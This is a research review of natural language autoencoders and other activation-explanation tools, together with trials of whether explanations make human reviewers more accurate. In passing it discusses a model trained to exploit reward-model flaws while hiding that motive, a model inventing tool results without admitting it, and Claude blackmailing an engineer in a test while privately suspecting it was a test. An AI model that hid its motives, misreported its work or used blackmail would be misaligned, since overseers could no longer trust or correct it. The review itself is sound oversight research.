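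Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, need neither questions nor labels. They consist of two altered copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation, h, in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description, z, made up of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads z and produces an estimate of h, written R(z). Training tries to make the average squared error small:

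L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns to predict h from z by ordinary regression. The verbaliser outputs text, so the error can't be backpropagated through its output in the usual way. It is trained with reinforcement learning instead, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small error.

This objective does not require readable English. In early runs that started from plain copies of the target, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving far from the style of those summaries. The descriptions are therefore readable because of this setup, and some of their content may come from it too.

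The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. For three Claude models, it was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The FVE measures how closely the reconstructions match the activations, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements are true or that the description covers the most important 70% of what the model knows. The depot's shortage of drivers could greatly affect the forecast but account for very little of the variation in the activations.

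### Why a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying an activation and explaining what it does. Their example is a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. If someone replaced the part about softening bad news with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. Similarly, a description of a parcel forecast could get its score from naming the depot and still give a false account of why the model predicted "on time".

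Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much the reconstructor depends on true statements by deleting statements one at a time. Deleting true statements raised the error more than deleting false ones, which is encouraging. But deleting false statements related to the text also raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth as such. Both patterns were noisy. Every statement in the test was also about the input text, so the test does not show whether false statements about the model's reasoning would increase the error.

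Training can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four possible activations of length 1, pointing up, down, left and right. The description "left or right" rules out half of them. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. The expected squared error stays at 2, so the verbaliser gains nothing by including the description.

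Better reconstruction can accompany worse descriptions. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders on three open models, unsupported statements and writing faults became more common as the FVE rose. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions became more informative on all their tests during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, they became less likely to reveal how a model had worked out a mathematics answer, although reconstruction kept improving. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that reconstructing activations more accurately did not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

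A verbaliser and reconstructor that train together might also develop a private code, in which words mean something different to the pair than to a human reader. This doesn't seem to be a large problem so far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that rewording by an outside model barely changed most reconstructions across 60 conversations, though it ruined a few. Reordering the words did more damage, so the reconstructor probably relied on sentence structure as well as keywords.

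### An edited rhyme, faulty training data and a hidden motive

Since a good score can't establish that a description is true, researchers have looked for other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results, Δ, to steer the model:

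h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength α was high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. This result is good evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, but weaker evidence that it held a plan, because a direction built from the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely.

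A second experiment partly answers this objection. A system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice, but point out that it might represent the task's instructions rather than a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the publicly available version of the model.

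The descriptions also helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The team came to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

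The search confirmed the explanation, but people might have thought of it without the descriptions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a short account of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 included the correct cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. Across the four cases they took from the autoencoder paper, the success rate was never below six in ten. Three of the researchers had also worked on the autoencoders.

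The auditing benchmark has a clearer baseline. Its target is the model that puts chocolate in recipes because it believes the systems scoring its answers favour this. An AI auditor succeeds if it discovers that the model knows it is exploiting flaws in those systems. Anthropic reports that auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the target's training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Auditors without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help, because they revealed features for individual habits but not the motive behind them.

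These success rates are low, but the difference is large, and the autoencoder's own training data did not include the documents that taught the target about the flaws. However, its verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it had learned from those documents before the autoencoder's training began. It could therefore have been describing its own knowledge rather than what the target was representing at that moment. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, because the copy learned the same things. It does matter to a parcel reviewer, who needs to know what the model used for one forecast.

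### The same answers from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked whether earlier tests of verbalisers required activations. The tests asked for facts such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. The researchers gave a verbaliser the target's activations and a question. For comparison, they gave the same type of model the question and the target's input text instead of its activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

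| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbaliser trained to answer questions | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patching | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Although the averages for Llama were equal, the trained verbaliser did better than the text on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). Overall, a good score on these questions is not evidence of privileged information. Li and colleagues also trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This method matched the trained verbaliser on most kinds of fact when it used the activations of every token. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the question's subject and answering from its own memory.

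These results show that the tests were too easy, not that verbalisers can't read a model's knowledge. To test that, Li and colleagues gave the target knowledge that the verbaliser lacked. They invented people with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies and interviews. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes. In a third, the names and the attributes were both made up. These are the results for country of origin, with Llama as the model:

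| Version | Input text only | Trained verbaliser | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbaliser did well only when someone could guess the answer from the name. In the made-up version, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them. When the verbaliser was given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes more often than the shuffled ones.

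In a reverse test, the researchers gave the verbaliser knowledge that the target lacked. An accurate verbaliser should have scored zero, but the trained one scored between 0.12 and 0.45. Some of its correct answers may have been guesses from a short list of options, but none could have come from the target's knowledge.

Studies of models that hide a secret word suggest instead that descriptions can reveal a model's own knowledge. Researchers train a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever using it. Karvonen and colleagues found that their activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the input, so the oracle could not have found it by reconstructing the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations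 from those of each model trained to hide a word, and descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models.

The results probably disagree because the verbalisers had seen the word "moon" in training and only had to recognise it, whereas they had never seen the made-up names and foods. If so, a verbaliser could report that a depot is short of drivers, since that is a familiar idea with common words for it. It would probably fail to describe a regularity that people have no name for, or would describe something more familiar instead. Secret words may also be unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow task can leave a concept active where nothing in the text explains it, and an auditor can look for that mismatch.

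### Invented details

Autoencoder descriptions often contain false statements. In one of Anthropic's examples, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Lek and colleagues measured how common this is in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They split the descriptions into separate claims and had a language model compare each with the text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a reader who had only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

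Both results can hold because a description can get the subject right even when its details are wrong. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that a real name was coming, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two share an ending with the true name, so the activation may have contained some information about it.

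In these percentages, "unsupported" means only that the text doesn't back the claim. A correct statement about a shortage of drivers would count as unsupported if the order page didn't mention it. Checking claims against the text therefore can't distinguish privileged information from invented claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read for themes, look for independent confirmation, check claims about the input against the input itself, and give more weight to a claim that appears at several nearby tokens. Their tests give some support for relying on themes and repetition. Claims about themes were true more often than specific claims, and true claims recurred across the last ten tokens of a text more often than false ones. But again these were claims about the text, and a verbaliser biased towards one explanation for late parcels could repeat the same false reason at every token. Checking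 for repetition also takes more tokens. At about 500 tokens per description, one description for each of the reviewer's 500 parcels takes 250,000 tokens a week, and ten for each takes 2.5 million.

Šekrst and Geld object that independent confirmation is hardest to get where people most need it. Researchers could test the explanation for the Russian replies by searching the training data, but no record exists of whether a model secretly believes something. Šekrst and Geld suggest printing statements that identify an activation separately from statements about its purpose, and marking the latter as untested until an experiment supports them.

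Newer training methods reduce invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage that rewarded claims a judge could confirm from the text and penalised those it could refute. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little harm on most other tests. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward doesn't apply to claims about the model's reasoning, because nobody can check those against the text.

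*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. The first rebuilds the source text from an activation, and the second answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so people can see whether a mistake came from the reconstruction or the answer. On questions about a text's general meaning, the method scored 0.59 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.45 for the best rival method. This approach is less suitable for the parcel reviewer, because its first step aims to reproduce the input, and the reviewer already has the order page.

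### The model's reasons

A reviewer who asks why the model predicted "on time" wants to know what would have changed its forecast. Karvonen and colleagues tested this kind of question on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of random-number code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

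The researchers collected 1,294 claims about Gemma of the form "this edit to the prompt would substantially change this behaviour". They had tried every edit, so they knew which claims were true. A second model then estimated the chance that each claim was true, using either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three interpretability tools. The table gives AUROCs for three such predictors.

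| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed, but almost never connected them. The descriptions that Opus chose to read explicitly stated the cause for three of the 479 true claims.

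The descriptions did sometimes help. Gemma recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot generate text, and the descriptions contained no sign that Gemma had registered this limitation. The predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change the recommendation. In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor decided that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. Gemma had actually copied a default setting from the instructions for another tool. A reviewer could easily accept the predictor's mistaken explanation because it was sensible and relevant.

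This result is limited because the tools could only read activations, not alter them, and the questions were about odd behaviour in conversations rather than errors in forecasts. But it is the closest existing test of whether descriptions convey a model's reasons, and the predictors could read the conversations themselves, just as the reviewer can read the order page.

Bazzani and Mossing obtained a similar result with a narrower question. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to test whether it had caused the error. Descriptions gave some indication of whether the mark was the cause, but neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the autoencoder strengthened this indication. They suggest that activations may contain little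 information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

### Its doubts and unstated knowledge

Descriptions may be more useful for finding a model's doubts. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. The descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest the model represented the result as invented. The scores varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare autoencoders, so a company couldn't yet rely on descriptions to detect invented results.

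A description that mentions no doubt is weak evidence that the model has none. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that didn't mention this suspicion, even at tokens right next to those remarks. Descriptions can therefore also miss doubts that the model never writes down.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report well. They asked Qwen to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This is good evidence that descriptions can make unreported knowledge available. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and was far more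 accurate than Qwen was with either source. A company with a small forecaster may therefore learn more by showing the order page to a stronger model. It doesn't have that option if the forecaster is already the strongest model available, or if the forecaster learned from private delivery records that no other model has seen.

In a repeatable setting, the parcel company can use descriptions without deciding whether they are true. Suppose that over ten weeks, the descriptions of 400 forecasts mention a staff shortage, and 160 of those forecasts turn out wrong. That 40% error rate, compared with 10% overall, makes the phrase a useful warning even if some of the depots were fully staffed. The company would still have to check whether the order pages alone could identify the same forecasts. Unlike a probe's score, the phrase also gives the reviewer a specific claim to check by calling the depot.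 If the company had neither outcomes nor a depot to call, it would have to rely on the description itself.

### Controls for privileged information

Several comparisons could show whether a description contains the model's own knowledge:

1. **Use the input alone.** Researchers give the input to a copy of the target and to the strongest model available, and ask both the same questions. A description has to improve on these answers to be worth reading.
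2. **Rebuild the input from the activations.** If the rebuilt text gives equally good answers, the verbaliser may only be recovering the input.
3. **Ask the target directly.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect descriptions to have two advantages over a follow-up question, since the target might answer dishonestly or work out something it hadn't considered earlier. A comparison would show whether either advantage is real.
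4. **Swap descriptions between similar cases.** Lek and colleagues use pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If a reader answers equally well with the wrong description, it conveys only the general subject. (Trials with people can use swapped descriptions as placebo explanations.)
5. **Keep the text and change the model.** *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) runs the same message through models that hide different words, and uses one unchanged verbaliser for all of them. Any consistent difference between the descriptions must come from the models.
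6. **Mismatch the knowledge in both directions.** The verbaliser should report facts that only the target has learned, and should not attribute its own knowledge to a target that lacks it.
7. **Use cases with a known answer.** *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) builds stories and marketplace scenes from fixed templates, so researchers know exactly what the true content is and don't need a judge to decide.
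8. **Edit the claim and steer.** Šekrst and Geld propose changing only the part of a description that gives the reason. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported that part. If it moves, researchers can steer with the difference and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts, and by more than it does with a random direction.

The first three controls matter most to the parcel company because it could use them instead. The last control comes closest to testing a reason, but a failure would be hard to interpret because steering often fails even when a model uses the information.

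## Do explanations make human reviewers more accurate?

Even a true description of the parcel model's reasons is useful only if the reviewer judges its forecasts more accurately after reading it. Researchers have tested many kinds of explanation on people, including highlighted words, coloured X-rays and written reasoning. Very few of these came from a model's activations, so most of the evidence applies only indirectly to mechanistic interpretability.

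### What a trial can measure

Some trials measure whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will output. Others measure whether people catch the model's errors, or whether a person and a model together do better than either alone. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. A reviewer who knew that the parcel model relied on late scans could predict many of its forecasts without knowing which ones were wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that tests of whether people can guess a model's output may be misleading about which explanations improve decisions.

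To measure how many errors people catch, researchers need to know where the errors are. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and asked people which step was wrong. It scored noticing an error separately from identifying the step that contained it, because someone can correctly reject an argument for the wrong reason.

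An explanation can raise reviewers' overall accuracy even when it leads them to catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 ordinary parcel forecasts, of which 900 are right. Each forecast is either "late" or "on time", so rejecting a wrong one corrects it, while rejecting a right one creates a mistake. The figures below are invented.

| | Reviewer, no explanation | Reviewer with explanation | Model alone |
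|---|---|---|---|
| Right forecasts accepted (of 900) | 810 | 873 | 900 |
| Wrong forecasts caught (of 100) | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| All forecasts accepted | 870 | 948 | 1,000 |
| Final answers correct | 850 | 898 | 900 |

The explanation makes the reviewer trust the forecasts more. Accuracy rises from 85% to 89.8%, because most forecasts are right and the reviewer now rejects fewer of the correct ones. But over-reliance also increases, with the reviewer accepting 75 wrong forecasts instead of 60. The company would have done slightly better using the forecasts without a reviewer.

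Whether the extra trust pays off depends on the share of forecasts that are wrong, e:

accuracy = (1 − e) × (share of right forecasts accepted) + e × (share of wrong forecasts caught)

With the explanation, the reviewer accepts 97% of correct forecasts instead of 90%, but catches only 25% of wrong ones instead of 40%. The explanation therefore improves accuracy only if fewer than about 32% of the forecasts are wrong. About half of the forecasts chosen by a probe are wrong. If the reviewer behaved the same way on 500 flagged forecasts, 260 of them wrong, about 320 final answers would be correct without the explanation and 298 with it. A trial on ordinary cases could therefore favour an explanation that makes the reviewer less accurate on the cases they actually see.

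### Highlighted words and coloured X-rays

Bansal and colleagues looked at eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help. In every one, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. They therefore ran an experiment in which people and AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

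On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. Adding explanations to the recommendation and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a researcher had chosen the highlights by hand.

The overall change was small, but the changes were larger when cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong are considered separately. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there, and so learned to rely on it less. Participants found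 out the right answer after every review, much as a parcel reviewer eventually learns when the van arrived. Learning the outcome promptly may therefore protect people from over-reliance, at least when the mistakes are obvious.

Doctors are also vulnerable to bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heat maps on the X-rays, of the kind Ghassemi and her colleagues had criticised. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

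| Predictions from | No heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The maps made the fault visible, but clinicians recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points of accuracy they had lost. The 95% interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps might have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not restore all the lost accuracy. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it.

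A smaller trial found that heat maps added little benefit even though the AI's advice was useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could have come from looking at the scans again, because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

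A placebo explanation would help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of looking at the case again. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used placebo explanations in 10 cases, shuffling the reasons that accompanied an AI's suggested insulin doses without telling the doctors.

### Written reasoning from language models

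Language models can explain themselves in sentences, which doctors may find easier to use than colour highlighting on a lung image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

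| Format | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists diagnosed most accurately when they saw step-by-step reasoning, scoring 7.2 points higher than with the plain format. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it.

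Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. Better advice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model was correct. But when they kept only the cases that all three formats got right or all three got wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Most likely, the radiologists gained mainly by accepting more correct diagnoses, as the invented parcel reviewer did.

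Reviewers may also look harder at the evidence without catching more errors. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tracked people's eyes as they judged chest X-rays with 18 right and 6 wrong AI recommendations. Each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, so a difference in how people responded to right and wrong advice could also reflect how hard the images were.

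### What hundreds of experiments add up to

Two meta-analyses by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combine the results of such experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. The figures below are differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

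| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A gain of 0.53 would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Only 54 experiments in the newer analysis allowed this comparison. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding and coding the papers, with small checks by the researchers.

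Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone than experiments without one. This is weak evidence that explanations help reviewers catch errors. The experiments differed in many other ways, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. An explanation can also increase the gain just by persuading people to accept a good model's answers.

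They also found that people with AI did better against both benchmarks when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. A parcel company divides the work this way if the model decides most forecasts and the reviewer checks only a few. This finding is also exploratory, but it favours having the reviewer check selected forecasts over showing them an explanation for every one.

### How checking can strengthen a mistake

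Modulo Research studied people who had to judge a model on subjects they knew little about. In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four.

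Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model alone got wrong, but missed about 100 of the 576 that it got right. In 40 of those 72 cases, they reached the right answer by drawing contradictions out of the model or combining its replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

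Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The probabilities these participants gave were also less accurate overall. In the radiology trial, by contrast, doctors who saw a list of alternatives were more likely to follow the model's first choice when it was wrong. A list ranked by the model may encourage people to take the top item, whereas two opposing arguments leave them to choose.

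The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave people much more time. It had 106 freelancers and 48 questions on similar subjects. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to a question and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

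Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone, which was right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. A parcel reviewer could make the same mistake by reading ten descriptions, finding no mention of a driver shortage, and taking that as evidence that the depot is fully staffed.

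An influential 2022 experiment had more hopeful results, with people who talked to a model doing better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the results for its factual questions, they found that people did best without talking to the model. They suggest that people often answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy improves accuracy without anyone detecting an error in the model's answers. It stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, which is when informed oversight would be most valuable.

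These participants were not experts, and the questions were hard. A reviewer who has worked in parcel depots would probably do better. The models in these trials were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder for people to spot.

### People who have seen a model's internals

No controlled trial appears to have tested whether people check a model's predictions more accurately when they see a probe's score, SAE features or a verbaliser's description. This is a large gap, since better human judgement is the main benefit that supporters of informed oversight expect. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts were learning to choose their own moves rather than to check AlphaZero's, and the study had no control group.

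The nearest controlled trial is about designing chatbots. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. The researchers used the model's activations to predict how strongly each set of instructions would produce traits such as empathy, toxicity and a tendency to make things up. Only a randomly chosen group saw a chart of these predictions before chatting with their chatbot.

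People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more but did not revise their instructions more often. Karny and colleagues also found that participants' expectations differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse. That comparison assumes the scores are accurate, but in the researchers' own tests, the score for making things up was only weakly related to how much the instructions asked the chatbot to do so. The trial shows that activation scores can increase trust, but not whether the extra trust was deserved.

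Three other studies tested whether people could use the tools or understand the descriptions of features, but none measured how many wrong predictions people caught. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that ranks SAE features by how often the model is wrong when each feature is active. Five doctoral students used it for 30 minutes on a model that sorts news articles by topic. They liked the rankings, but some features made no sense to them. The tool also showed only a snippet of each article, so they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong. *ConceptViz* (2025) reports a similar usability study with 12 students. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), 24 experts read descriptions of features and wrote phrases to match them, which tests whether the descriptions are clear.

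The study closest to error-checking is *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), an interview study in which eight machine learning researchers and engineers investigated mistakes by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words printed on a picture misled the model. In the other, changing the person pictured from a man to a woman led it to choose a lower-status job. Participants first saw which SAE features had contributed most to each answer. They could then weaken or strengthen those features and see how the answer changed.

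Seven of the eight participants recognised the problem with printed words, and all eight recognised the gender bias. All eight corrected both problems, though one fixed the first after four attempts without understanding it. Before steering, some had trusted explanations because they sounded plausible, whereas afterwards six based their trust on what happened when they changed a feature. This is encouraging because a reviewer who tests an explanation is less likely to accept one that merely sounds right.

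The interviews can show how people reason with such a tool, but not whether it makes them more accurate. The study had no comparison group, and the tool displayed the true label beside each image, so nobody had to discover that the model was wrong. Both of the model's faults were visible in the pictures. Everyone used the features before the steering controls and did the tasks in the same order, so practice could explain some of the change. Several participants pointed out that correcting the model's answer on one picture may damage its answers on others. Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier works that had measured how steering affected users. One was *ConceptViz*. In the other, 190 people reported whether they noticed changes in the emotion of a text.

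The trials of explanations may not predict how people would use a probe. An explanation usually gives people reasons to accept a forecast, whereas a high probe score is a reason to doubt it. The confidence figures in Bansal and colleagues' experiment could likewise give people reason to doubt the AI, but they came with its recommendations, so the experiment can't show how much the figures helped on their own. People could also over-rely on a probe by accepting every forecast it didn't flag.

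### AI assistants that read the internals

People may never need to read activations themselves. An AI assistant could read the features and descriptions for all 500 flagged forecasts and tell the reviewer, for example, that one parcel is passing through a depot that seems short of drivers. The reviewer would then no longer have too much to read, and today's models are far better at reading than the models used in most of the trials.

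Language models can already do some of this reading. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and three people read explanations of SAE features and predicted when each feature would be active. The model agreed with the people on 97.3% of predictions, but the correlation between the resulting scores was lower, at 0.74. This agreement doesn't show that the model or the people could use the explanations to find a wrong forecast.

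A natural language autoencoder helped automated auditors with a harder task, discovering the hidden motive behind the chocolate recipes. But an auditor investigates one model at length, looking for something that researchers planted, and the researchers know whether the auditor has found it. A parcel assistant would have to judge hundreds of separate forecasts, most of them wrong for ordinary reasons. The test closest to this is the one on the causes of Gemma's odd behaviour, where interpretability tools did not help the AI predictors.

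The reviewer would also have to decide when to believe the assistant. GPT-4 gave the freelancers this kind of help by writing them a list of questions, but the list did not make them more accurate. Experts thought that only 39% of its questions on the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A current model would probably write better questions, but it might also be more persuasive when wrong.

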